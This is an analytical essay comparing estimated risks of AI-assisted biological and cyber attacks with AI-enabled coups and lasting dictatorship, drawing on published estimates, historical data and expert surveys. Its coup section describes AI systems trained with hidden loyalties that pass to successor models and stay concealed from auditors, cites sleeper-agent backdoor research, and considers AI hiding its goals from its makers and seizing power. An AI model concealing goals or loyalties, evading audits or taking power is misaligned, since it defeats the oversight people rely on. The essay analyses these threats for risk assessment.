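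Researchers still do not know how well test scores predict practical ability. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026) announced a grant to investigate this question.

Automation could eventually make the novice's skill matter less. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. People still had to build it, stock it and deal with some equipment failures, and its developers did not show that a novice could use it for dangerous work. In Righetti's model, such laboratories would raise the share of people able to make a virus, but they might also lower the share who are not stopped, if the operators check customers' requests.

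### Cyberattacks

Cyberattackers need no laboratory skills and work in the setting where AI helps novices most. AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, as Amodei noted, so the evidence that AI helps cyberattackers is stronger than the evidence that it helps people make biological weapons.

Each cyberattack usually does much less harm, and researchers measure that harm in money. Righetti values a death at about $8.75 million, following a United States government figure. On that scale, AI would have to add about $100 billion a year to the damage from cyberattacks to match the 12,000 extra deaths in his first AI scenario, and about $440 billion to match the rough mean of 50,000. Cyberattacks are common enough for researchers to compare predicted losses with actual ones, whereas no terrorist has yet started an epidemic.

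Access restrictions also affect cyber defence more directly, because software owners can use the same models as attackers to find flaws in their software. A restriction like the one on Mythos could therefore increase the damage if attackers obtain a similar model elsewhere before most owners can use one.

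## Estimates of AI-enabled seizures of power

Researchers have described in detail how someone might use AI to seize power, but few have quantified the risk. The fullest description is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group, or even one person, illegitimately seizes state power by relying on AI instead of human supporters. The report considers AI systems that outperform the best human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design, and control robots well enough to replace soldiers.

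### Why plotters have needed other people

A very small group can carry out a coup if many others do not resist. According to Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains such cases with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so plotters capture a radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, other soldiers go along and the coup succeeds.

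This rarely works in an established democracy, because soldiers there expect each other to stay loyal to the constitution. New rulers also need people to run the government and the economy. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that became so unpopular that it gave way to a more democratic one.

AI could remove this dependence in three ways. The simplest is for a leader to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Human staff can refuse an illegal order, delay it or tell a journalist about it. A president could argue openly that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson thinks this would violate the intention of the United States Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it, since it wasn't written with robot armies in mind. The danger rises sharply when AI can replace people completely, because a leader whose officials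 only use AI still needs those officials.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. If AI did all the research at an AI company, the chief executive could tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Eventually the company's AI might design weapons for the army, which would unknowingly deploy weapons loyal to the executive. No other human would have to join the conspiracy. Researchers have already trained simple "sleeper agents", such as a model that writes sound code until it sees a certain year and then adds security flaws. Davidson regards these as proof that the idea can work, but far too crude for a coup.

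The remaining route is exclusive access to AI that is much more capable than anyone else's. A small group could use it to hack the army's autonomous weapons, build new weapons in automated factories, or plan how to win elections and weaken the courts. AI would replace engineers, hackers and advisers who might have exposed the plan. In the earlier example of a plot that needs 100 people, replacing 95 of them with AI cut the chance of exposure from 87% to 10%. Anthropic's Mythos model brought the hacking part of this route closer in 2026, but hacking weapons can only enable a coup once armies rely heavily on autonomous systems.

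Exclusive access would also help with the other two methods. A president could ask a superhuman adviser how to get loyal systems adopted, and an executive could hide a loyalty from auditors who have weaker AI. Forethought therefore recommends that no single actor have exclusive access to any dangerous capability. It proposes sharing the most dangerous ones with several trusted bodies, such as auditors and both the executive and the legislature, and having more than one of them monitor how these capabilities are used. It does not recommend publishing everything, since that would help terrorists and hostile states.

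### Davidson's estimate

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 podcast interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson guessed that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States in the next thirty years was about 10%. He put the risk from existing political trends, ignoring AI, at about 2%. Subtracting the two suggests that AI would add about 8 percentage points, but it isn't clear whether his 10% includes coups that would have happened anyway.

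He gave three reasons for the increase. He expects AI to keep improving quickly, and even faster once it automates AI research. American politicians showed almost no interest in regulating AI companies. And the United States was already doing a poor job of constraining its president, so neither of the most likely plotters faced strong checks.

When the host asked about the risk within five years, Davidson called the question "really tough" and gave no figure. He would see little risk in that time if AI could not speed up its own development. But he could not rule out AI research being automated within three years, a few people controlling superintelligent AI a year later, and one of them taking power a year after that.

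Davidson expects the danger to pass eventually. If AI systems throughout the government, army and economy obeyed the law and reported suspicious orders, a coup would be almost impossible unless most people wanted one. On this view, the yearly risk would rise and then fall. A constant yearly risk that gives 10% over 30 years would give 19% over 60, but if the risk falls, the second 30 years might add very little. If the whole 10% were concentrated in a single decade, the risk during that decade would be about 1% a year.

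That safe state is hard to reach. Someone has to decide what the systems will treat as lawful, and Forethought warns that AI trained to defer completely to a committee on this question would let the committee stage a coup. Whoever controls AI during the transition could also prevent these safeguards from being adopted.

Other published probabilities are scarce. Hadshar considers the chance of extreme concentration of power "high enough to be very concerning" but gives no figure.

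### A cross-check from history

Historical rates can test Davidson's 2%, though not the increase he expects from AI. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) compiled a worldwide dataset of coups, counting a coup as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days. Forethought puts the number of successful coups in those years at over 200. Assuming an average of about 140 countries, that is roughly 2.3% per country per year, or about 50% over thirty years. This rate is a poor guide to the United States, because established democracies have very few coups.

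Data on the breakdown of democracy are more relevant. *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman 2021) used four datasets that rate or classify governments, including Polity and Freedom House. In the Polity data, which go back to the early 1800s, coups caused 44% of breakdowns and elected leaders who undermined democracy caused 49%. In the Freedom House data, which begin in 1972, the figures are 23% and 76%. Coups have become much rarer, so the most relevant precedent for an AI-enabled seizure of power in a democracy may be an elected leader who gradually removes checks on their power.

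In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, Treisman used the United States' income, economic growth, political history and neighbours to estimate its risk of democratic breakdown. Using Polity data, he put the probability in 2016 at less than 1 in 3,000 a year, or less than 1% over thirty years. No democracy had ever failed with an income per person above $22,000, or after surviving for 65 years.

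Under the same model, Germany's risk in 1932 was 78 times the American figure, or at most 2.6%, a year before Hitler dismantled its democracy. A low yearly probability is therefore weak evidence that a particular country is safe. The model's inputs also barely reflect what a country's leaders are doing. A president who ignored the courts would hardly change the country's income or its years of democratic experience.

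A cruder calculation shows how much we can infer from a record without failures. Suppose rich, long-established democracies have gone 1,000 country-years without a failure. If the true risk were 0.3% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no failures in that time, and the risk over thirty years would be almost 9%. The record is therefore compatible with Davidson's 2%, but also with much lower and somewhat higher figures.

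Partial erosion is much more common than breakdown. AFT's *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy* reports 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries, including the United States, between 1995 and 2022, based on V-Dem's expert surveys. With roughly 90 democracies in an average year, the rate is about 0.9% per democracy per year.

| Basis for the estimate | Yearly rate | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Successful coups, all countries, 1950–2010 | 2.3% | 50% |
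| Erosion of democracy, 1995–2022 | 0.9% | 24% |
| No failures in an assumed 1,000 country-years (upper limit) | 0.3% | 9% |
| Treisman's model, United States in 2016 | Under 0.03% | Under 1% |
| Davidson, without AI | 0.07% | 2% |
| Davidson, with AI | 0.35% | 10% |

The yearly rates for Davidson assume a constant risk, but he does not. His 2% is at least twice Treisman's figure, a gap that seems reasonable if American politics has become more dangerous in ways the model doesn't capture. Political scientists disagree about whether it has. *Why Democracies Survive*, which analyses 1920 to 2019, concludes that affluent democracies remain very likely to endure. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that older theories would have revealed the risk of backsliding, particularly in the United States. Venezuela is Davidson's clearest example of a democracy that slid all the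 way into authoritarian rule. The Wilson Center's *Is Populism Really a Problem for Democracy?* lists it with Turkey and Thailand as the wealthiest democracies ever to revert to autocracy, but all three are much poorer than the United States.

The past can't show whether AI would multiply the risk by five, because all these breakdowns happened in countries that ran on human labour, but it does offer some evidence about one mechanism. Governments funded by oil depend less on taxing their citizens, and Forethought suggests that taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. Treisman found that democracies with large oil and gas revenues broke down more often in the Freedom House data, but the other datasets showed no clear link. He also cites research suggesting that rich democracies last because educated, well-connected citizens can monitor and resist their leaders. If AI made those citizens'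 labour unnecessary, strikes would lose much of their force and high income might protect democracy less than it used to.

### Objections

Armies may automate slowly. Hadshar cites the prediction platform Metaculus, which gives a 30% chance that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030, and automating an army would take far more than one such weapon. Forethought replies that military rivalry will speed up adoption and that a coup needs only part of the armed forces. Davidson suggests that 10% of the forces might be enough if the other 90% did nothing.

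But a company would have a harder task than a president. An automated army would consist of hundreds of different AI systems, and the company would have to build hidden control into enough of them while military reviewers looked for it. Davidson accepts that this might be impossible. He also notes that someone could discover a hidden loyalty years later by testing a stored copy of the model with better methods. Neither problem would stop a president who openly demanded loyal systems, or one who used AI to weaken courts and elections without an automated army.

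Opposition parties, courts and competing companies could use their own AI to uncover a plot or organise resistance. Davidson replies that however good their software was, they could not install it on the government's robots. His reply is persuasive when the army is already loyal to one person. A plotter who relies on exclusive access needs a large, lasting lead, and Hadshar accepts that AI may not speed up its own development enough to give anyone such a lead.

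This disagreement greatly affects the estimated risk. In the earlier formula for a few controllers, giving each rival a 50% chance of stopping an attempt cut the yearly risk with five controllers by a factor of about 16.

A plotter's AI might also take power for itself. AXRP host Daniel Filan argued that an executive who creates a secretly loyal AI has learned that AI can hide its goals. Filan thought even a 5% chance that the AI was also hiding its goals from the executive might deter someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson answered that the company could have much better tests than outsiders, and that if it already trusted the AI enough to sell it, adding a secret loyalty need not make the AI much less trustworthy. He conceded that a plotter would probably have to push the army to adopt AI faster than other companies did, so fear of misaligned AI would discourage some attempts.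 An overconfident plotter might go ahead anyway, seize the country and then lose it to the AI. Analysts could count that outcome under concentrated abuse or under AI takeover, but should not count it under both.

The most basic problem with the 10% estimate is that it is one person's guess. Davidson gave no range and did not derive it from smaller estimates. He also studies this danger for a living, and people tend to work on dangers they already consider serious.

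Such a figure is very sensitive to its assumptions, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI becomes capable enough within thirty years, a 40% chance that a small group then controls enough of it without effective checks, a 50% chance that the group attempts a coup, and a 60% chance that the attempt succeeds. The product is 8.4%, close to the increase that Davidson attributes to AI. If a sceptic lowers each of the four estimates by a third, the product falls to 1.7%. If someone more worried raises each by a fifth, it rises to 17%. None of these adjustments is unreasonable, but the highest result is about ten times the lowest.

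### Comparison with the models of biological attack

Righetti's model of lone attackers also relies heavily on judgement, but a critic can dispute one factor and recalculate the result. The Active Site trial then tested part of the reasoning, and forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of human-caused epidemics after learning the results. Davidson's 10% has no separate factors that a trial could correct. Righetti also gave wide intervals for his results, and Davidson's single figure looks more precise only because he did not state his uncertainty.

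For biological attacks, researchers have data on people's training and laboratory skills, but very little on how many would try. The historical record contains hundreds of coup attempts, and nobody doubts that some leaders want more power, but evidence is missing on how far AI could replace the people who used to obstruct them.

If Righetti's central yearly figures stayed constant for thirty years, the chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker during that period would rise from about 4% without AI to 26% with it. That increase of about 22 points is larger than Davidson's 8 points. But Righetti's figures cover the whole world and include epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths, while Davidson's cover one country, whose coup leaders might later dominate others. Davidson told AXRP that he ranks AI-enabled coups above AI-assisted biological attacks in importance, but that he had not thought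 about the comparison in depth.

Researchers could fill some of the gaps. One team could train a hidden loyalty into a model and another could try to find it, to measure the detection rate at different levels of access to the model and its training data. Forethought recommends a broader exercise in which testers try to obtain an AI company's unrestricted model and tamper with its successors, under conditions as realistic as possible. Davidson also suggests tracking how far the leading companies are ahead of open models, how much of the government and army AI has automated, and how much legislators and courts can see of how AI is used. Detection rates would be most useful for estimating the risk of a secret plot inside a company, and much less useful for estimating the risk from a president who openly demands loyal systems, since that outcome depends on whether other people in government refuse.

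## Evidence on recovery from disaster and from dictatorship

Davidson's 10% is an estimate of how likely an AI-enabled coup is, but its expected harm also depends on how long the new regime would last. Suppose a regime does an amount of harm h each year and has a chance r of ending each year. It does harm in its first year for certain, in its second with probability 1 − r, in its third with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected total is

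h × [1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] = h / r

The table applies this to the hypothetical dictatorship from the start of the comparison, which had a 0.5% chance of arising each year and oppressed 100 million people. The last column gives the break-even severity, at which the dictatorship's expected harm equals that of the 10,000 expected deaths from diffuse misuse, assuming each person who dies loses 50 years of life.

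| Yearly chance of ending (r) | Average duration | Person-years of oppression if it arises | Expected person-years | Break-even loss per year of oppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 2 billion | 10 million | 5% of the year's value |
| 1% | 100 years | 10 billion | 50 million | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 100 billion | 500 million | 0.1% |

If r is 5%, people can reasonably disagree about which danger is worse. If r is 0.1%, the dictatorship does more expected harm unless a year of oppression takes away less than a thousandth of that year's value for its victims, a claim few people would accept. But the estimate then depends on the distant future, because only 5% of the expected harm falls within the first 50 years, compared with about 92% when r is 5%.

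### How autocracies end

Since the Second World War, about 5% of autocratic regimes have ended each year. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, which governed for a combined 4,587 years. Even if all of them had ended by 2010, the rate would be only about 6% a year. It varied by type, from about 2% for monarchies to 13% for military regimes.

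Oppression often continues after a regime ends. More than half of the breakdowns led to another autocracy, as in Iran in 1979, when clerics replaced the Shah. If r is 5% a year but only half of all endings bring democracy, people wait an average of 40 years for it instead of 20. Geddes and colleagues likewise found that survival roughly doubles when it is measured up to democratisation instead of the regime's fall.

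The definition of a regime matters too. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, treat any substantial change in the rules for choosing leaders as the start of a new regime. Including democracies, they find 925 regimes where Geddes and colleagues find 487. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as one regime, while Djuve and colleagues divide it into three, with breaks at the invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. The finer division is more useful for estimating harm in this case, because the 1953 coup replaced the government with a much less democratic one.

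The formula also assumes that r stays constant. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow?* reports that the reigns of Chinese emperors ended at a constant rate for over two thousand years. Half of all reigns ended within ten years, which implies a rate of about 6.7% a year. For whole states, however, an article on the website Resilience reports that the risk of ending rose for two centuries and then levelled off. Neither result is about modern dictatorships, but they give little support to the idea that regimes naturally become permanent if they survive long enough.

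A dictator's death rarely ends the regime. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime survived the following year in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when the leader left office in any other way. Coups took place in 6% of the years in which a dictator died, compared with 32% of the years in which one left by other means, the two researchers wrote for Good Authority. Even where one person dominates the system, the regime survives the leader's death about 80% of the time, a researcher told Meduza in *A very grim portrait* (2023).

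In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied autocrats who had ruled for at least 20 years, using data from 1992 to 2019. Death in office accounted for 31% of their exits, popular revolt for 24% and coups for 10%. A year after these leaders left office, the same regime was still in power in 45% of cases, a new autocracy had replaced it in 31%, and the country had become a democracy in 24%. When leaders left after less than 20 years, democracy followed 48% of the time. Long rule seems to damage the parties, courts and civic groups that a democracy needs, though dictators may also last longer where institutions are already weak.

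Protesters usually succeed only if the people around the leader are divided. In Burkina Faso, several of Blaise Compaoré's allies had deserted him and parts of the army had mutinied before mass protests made him resign in 2014. In Uzbekistan, Islam Karimov's security forces fired on protesters in Andijan in 2005, and he ruled until he died. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that the main thing rulers who died in office had in common was an elite that agreed on using repression.

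Low income and slow or negative growth were also associated with a higher risk of regime breakdown in Djuve and colleagues' data on more than 1,900 regimes since 1789. Low income was especially associated with breakdown through popular uprisings. These data include democracies, so the effect on dictatorships alone may differ.

### Caplan's argument about stable totalitarianism

The economist Bryan Caplan has asked whether the worst kind of dictatorship could last much longer than past ones did. His chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008) concerns governments that tried to change human nature by force, such as those of Stalin, Mao and Hitler. In a summary for Econlib (2005), he says the best thing about these governments was how briefly they lasted. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before its enemies destroyed it. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin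 died, and China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao.

Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes ended because of something inherent in totalitarianism or by luck. He thinks their main weakness is succession, because a later leader may not share the founder's beliefs. A totalitarian state could protect future leaders from doubt by isolating them from the outside world, but it would then fall behind its freer rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate everyone without falling behind. Caplan therefore fears political moves towards world government, and any technology that solves the succession problem. One of his examples, which he quotes in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, is genetic screening to keep independent thinkers out of the ruling party.

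The figure of 87% does not contradict him, because it measures whether regimes survive rather than how much harm they do. The Communist parties stayed in power after Stalin and Mao died, but h, the harm per year, fell. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found more broadly that repression usually eased in the five years after a long-serving autocrat left. Succession may therefore affect how cruel a regime remains more than how long it lasts.

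Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He admitted in a post for Econlib (2008) that this involved guesswork. Spread evenly, that chance would be only about 0.15% in any thirty years. But a 5% chance of at least a thousand years of totalitarian rule over the whole world amounts to an expected 50 years or more. The career-advice group 80,000 Hours gives a chance below 1% in its profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

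### Could AI make a regime permanent?

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI could keep an institution pursuing its founders' goals for millions of years. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

An institution would first have to preserve its goals. AI systems could store a detailed understanding of what the founders wanted, with copies in many places, and use error correction to keep the copies accurate. For example, if each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of nine is wrong about once in 80 million times.

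The institution would then need staff who kept to those goals. AI systems could do all the work, but their goals might change as they learned. To prevent this, the institution could restart an original copy of the AI for each important decision, or have many copies vote. At the extreme, it could forbid any philosophical or scientific work that might lead the systems to reconsider their goals.

Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. If it began with most of the world's economic and military power, it would have the resources to watch everyone else and stop them building weapons or a rival institution. Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and third steps solid and the second less certain. They argue that such an institution is feasible but don't estimate how likely anyone is to build it. The institution could also serve good ends, such as protecting democracy or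 enforcing a ban on dangerous weapons.

A regime could start without all this technology if it were stable enough to last a few decades and used the time to become more secure. Suppose its yearly chance of falling is 5% in the first decade and halves in each decade after that. It then has about a 36% chance of never falling, and so an infinite expected duration, although in its first decade it looks no more secure than an ordinary autocracy.

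AI would affect each cause of collapse differently. The leader's death might matter least to how long a dictatorship lasts. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. But an AI that preserved the founder's goals could prevent the easing of repression that followed the deaths of Stalin and Mao.

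Divisions within the elite are probably more important. A ruler with loyal AI soldiers and officials would not need the elite to agree on repression, and protesters could no longer hope that troops would change sides. AI could also help a ruler avoid economic failure if it produced growth and tax revenue without the population's work. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz add that long-serving dictators make mistakes because they surround themselves with people who tell them what they want to hear. AI advisers and surveillance might give them better information, although a dictator could prefer an AI that flatters.

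Foreign defeat is the hardest cause of a regime's collapse for AI to remove, because other countries would have AI too. Hadshar notes that no country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and that most powerful people have an interest in stopping a rival from taking control of everything. AI might make a regime that doesn't dominate the world last much longer, but not forever. If AI cut a regime's yearly chance of collapse from 5% to 0.5%, the regime would last 200 years on average.

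Another objection is that voting among copies works only if they make independent errors. If every copy has the same design flaw, they will all vote the same wrong way. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue a chosen goal. If a regime's AI failed to pursue the regime's goal, the population would not necessarily be freed, since the AI might take power from the regime and keep it.

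*Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses doubt that any system could oppress people for more than a hundred generations. One reply suggests that a world government might breed docile citizens or read their minds. Both claims go well beyond any evidence. The historical data support a narrower claim, that loyal AI would weaken several of the main causes of collapse and so reduce r. How far r would fall depends mainly on whether strong rival powers remained.

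### Recovery from mass death

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people from 1347 to 1351. England did not regain its earlier population until the seventeenth century, partly because plague kept returning. But its monarchy, courts and church survived, and real wages eventually rose because labourers were scarcer. Serfdom declined in western Europe, while landlords in much of eastern Europe later imposed it more harshly.

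The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 million people, or nearly 3% of the world's population, though estimates range from about 17 million to 100 million. India was among the worst-hit countries, and its 1921 census counted slightly fewer people than its 1911 census. From 1921 to 1931, its population grew by about 11%.

A population growing by 1% a year recovers from losing half its people in about 70 years, 90% in about 230 years, and 99% in about 460 years. Growth can be much slower, as it was in England. Both epidemics left tools, buildings and knowledge intact, and neither shows whether a modern economy could keep working after losing most of its engineers, farmers and power plant operators.

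The duration formula also applies to the aftermath of a catastrophe. Suppose an engineered pandemic kills four billion people, each of whom loses 50 years of life, and the four billion survivors lose a tenth of the value of each year until society recovers. Suppose also that the chance of recovery is 2% per year. The deaths take away 200 billion years of life, and the aftermath takes away the equivalent of another 20 billion. Most of the harm from a survivable catastrophe therefore comes at once, unless recovery is extremely slow, while most of the harm from a dictatorship usually comes later.

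This changes if a collapse damages humanity's long-term prospects. The forum essay *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* argues that analysts should ask whether humanity would eventually reach a secure future in space, possibly after several collapses, and not just whether it would recover once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each technological civilisation has a 50% chance of reaching that future, a 10% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of collapsing and starting again. If every new attempt has the same odds, the chance of eventual success is 83% both before and after a collapse, so a collapse does no long-term harm.

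Later civilisations may have worse odds of success, because earlier ones will have used up the accessible fossil fuels and eventually the phosphorus needed for fertiliser. If each new start halves the chance of success and raises the chance of extinction to match, the overall chance of success is 63% for the first civilisation and 31% after one collapse. A collapse would then be half as bad as extinction. The essay suggests that pandemics may do less lasting damage than nuclear wars because they leave more resources behind. That is somewhat reassuring about biological attacks, but the essay does not estimate how likely recovery is.

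### Extinction

Extinction is as permanent as any dictatorship could be, so concentrated abuse is not always worse than widespread misuse just because it could last a long time. Huemer (2020) estimates that extinction would prevent about 100 trillion future lives, assuming humanity would otherwise last a million years with eight billion people living 80 years each. By that count, extinction would be about 12,500 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. A plague that killed 99% of people and left the rest able to rebuild would be far less bad than one that killed everyone.

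The same calculation can be applied to a permanent world dictatorship. If it lasted the whole million years and took away a tenth of the value of each life, the loss would equal 10 trillion lives, or a tenth of the loss from extinction. The dictatorship would have to be ten times as likely as extinction to have the same expected harm. Someone who gives little weight to people not yet born would care far less about both outcomes and more about deaths and oppression in the next few decades.

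These figures make the probability of complete extinction very important, but we can't determine it from past attacks or epidemics. An attack that killed 100 million people would be worse than any in history, but humanity would almost certainly survive it. Counting Huemer's 100 trillion lives as lost in every large attack would therefore greatly exaggerate the harm from diffuse misuse.

### How one danger can lead to the other

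An attack can help someone take power. In February 1933, the day after an arsonist set fire to the German parliament, Hitler's government obtained a decree that suspended civil liberties and stayed in force until 1945. Caplan worries that exaggerated fear of catastrophe could similarly be used to justify a world government that turns totalitarian.

Most attacks have not had such effects. After September 11, 2001, the United States Congress expanded surveillance with the Patriot Act, but elections continued and some of the new powers lapsed in 2020. Japan did not ban Aum Shinrikyo, because an official commission decided in 1997 that the group no longer posed enough of a threat. Hitler was already in office and looking for a pretext, which suggests that the danger after an attack depends heavily on who is governing.

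Even a small chance that an attack leads to dictatorship can add a great deal to its expected harm. Suppose an attack kills a million people, with a loss of 50 million years of life, and has a 1% chance of leading to the dictatorship in the first table. If a year of oppression loses a tenth of its value, the risk of dictatorship adds 2 million years (4% of the direct harm) when r is 5%, and 100 million years (twice the direct harm) when r is 0.1%. Preventing attacks may therefore also reduce concentrated abuse, provided the means of prevention do not give someone too much control.

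A seizure of power can also lead to mass death. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personalist dictators, who rule without a strong party or army to restrain them, faced exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37% of leaders of dominant-party regimes. They cite other studies showing that dictators who fear punishment are more likely to start wars. Their own preliminary evidence suggests that democracy is less likely to follow when a dictatorship collapses violently.

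AI could make this problem worse by blocking the less violent ways autocracies have ended. If obedient machines prevented coups, mutinies and negotiated departures, the regimes that still fell would be more likely to fall to foreign armies, as Nazi Germany did in a war that killed tens of millions of people.

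## Expert panels asked about both dangers

The estimates of biological attacks and of AI-enabled coups came from different people, who used different methods and counted different outcomes. A few surveys have asked the same experts about both dangers. In one, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 participants assessed 24 risks from AI for the five years to 2030.

Alexander Saeri and colleagues ran the study using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely they thought each level was. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a world where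 governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

The table compares the two categories closest to diffuse misuse and concentrated abuse, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who claimed expertise | 84 | 80 |
| Mean severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) |
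| Chance of catastrophe by 2030, pragmatic mitigations | 12% | 11% |
| Share of all experts who put it in their top three concerns | 26.8% | 23.5% |

Weapons and cyberattacks score slightly higher on every measure, but the lead is too small to be good evidence of a real difference. If the two groups of experts were independent, the gap of 3 percentage points would have an interval of roughly −6 to +12, so another sample of similar experts could easily have reversed the order. People who specialise in a risk may also overrate it. The last row partly checks for this, because everyone chose from all 24 risks, and the gap there was still only seven to nine people.

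### One level for a million deaths and for lock-in

An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost at least $100 billion, or brought "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". If an outcome involved several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to rate it at the highest level that any of those harms reached. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody therefore counted the same as a plague or a permanent dictatorship. At the $8.75 million per death that Righetti used, $100 billion is equivalent to about 11,000 deaths, and human extinction, which also counted as catastrophic, is about 700,000 times as bad.

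Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. They did not ask what share of the catastrophes from power centralisation would be lock-ins, so the next table gives expected harm, in death-equivalents, for several possible shares. Each catastrophe other than a lock-in counts as one million deaths.

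| Assumption | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralisation |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe is worse than 1 million deaths | 210,000 | 180,000 |
| 1% of power catastrophes are lock-ins, each equal to 100 million deaths | 210,000 | 360,000 |
| 10% are lock-ins | 210,000 | 2.0 million |
| All are lock-ins | 210,000 | 18 million |
| 10% are lock-ins, and 10% of weapons catastrophes kill 100 million people | 2.3 million | 2.0 million |

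If s is the share of lock-ins, the expected harm from power centralisation is 180,000 × (1 + 99s). This passes 210,000 when s is about one in 600, so a 0.03% chance of lock-in by 2030 is enough to make power centralisation the larger danger.

The last row reverses the order again, because an attack can also be far worse than the minimum for its level. If one weapons catastrophe in a thousand killed everyone alive, the expected harm in that column would be about 1.9 million. But if nine in ten of the weapons catastrophes were $100 billion cyberattacks without deaths, the 210,000 in the first row would fall to about 23,000. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence that the two dangers have similar expected harm. The ranking depends on how bad the catastrophes within the top level are, which the experts did not estimate.

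The scale also puts an "authoritarian takeover" among the "severe" harms, one level below lock-in. Davidson's guess was a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, but such a coup might not count as a catastrophe unless it looked permanent or spread abroad. The 18% is therefore not an estimate of how likely a coup is.

### What the two categories contain

The power centralisation category covers economic inequality as well as political power. One participant defended a severe rating by pointing out that ten companies, most of them AI firms, made up 38% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Another feared that the dominant firms would drive AI start-ups out of business. These may be serious problems, but neither is a seizure of power. Excluding such concerns would lower the 18%, but the size of the reduction can't be calculated from the published averages.

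Some abuse of concentrated control was counted outside the power centralisation category. Malicious surveillance, censorship and propaganda fell under "disinformation and influence", which 22.1% of experts put in their top three, and one participant mentioned the Uyghurs under discrimination. The weapons category covers autonomous weapons built by states as well as lone attackers with ordinary AI tools. A general's use of autonomous weapons against protesters would fit there at least as well as under power centralisation.

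The mitigations reduced both risks by about two fifths. Saeri and colleagues described them in a single sentence to avoid steering the answers, and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. One participant assumed the mitigations would address safety but not competition, which would do little about concentration. The researchers also did not ask about side effects. Experts could have imagined strict limits on access to AI when rating weapons but not when rating power centralisation, so the two reductions may not be achievable together.

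### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly puts new questions to AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry, and, for comparison, to superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth wave, on risk, ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

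| Median expert's forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the people alive (over 800 million) die within five years. The forecasts cover every way AI could cause this, including accidents and misaligned systems, so misuse accounts for only part of each figure, and the size of that part is unknown. They leave out most of the harm from concentrated abuse, since a world dictatorship that killed few people would not count, however long it lasted.

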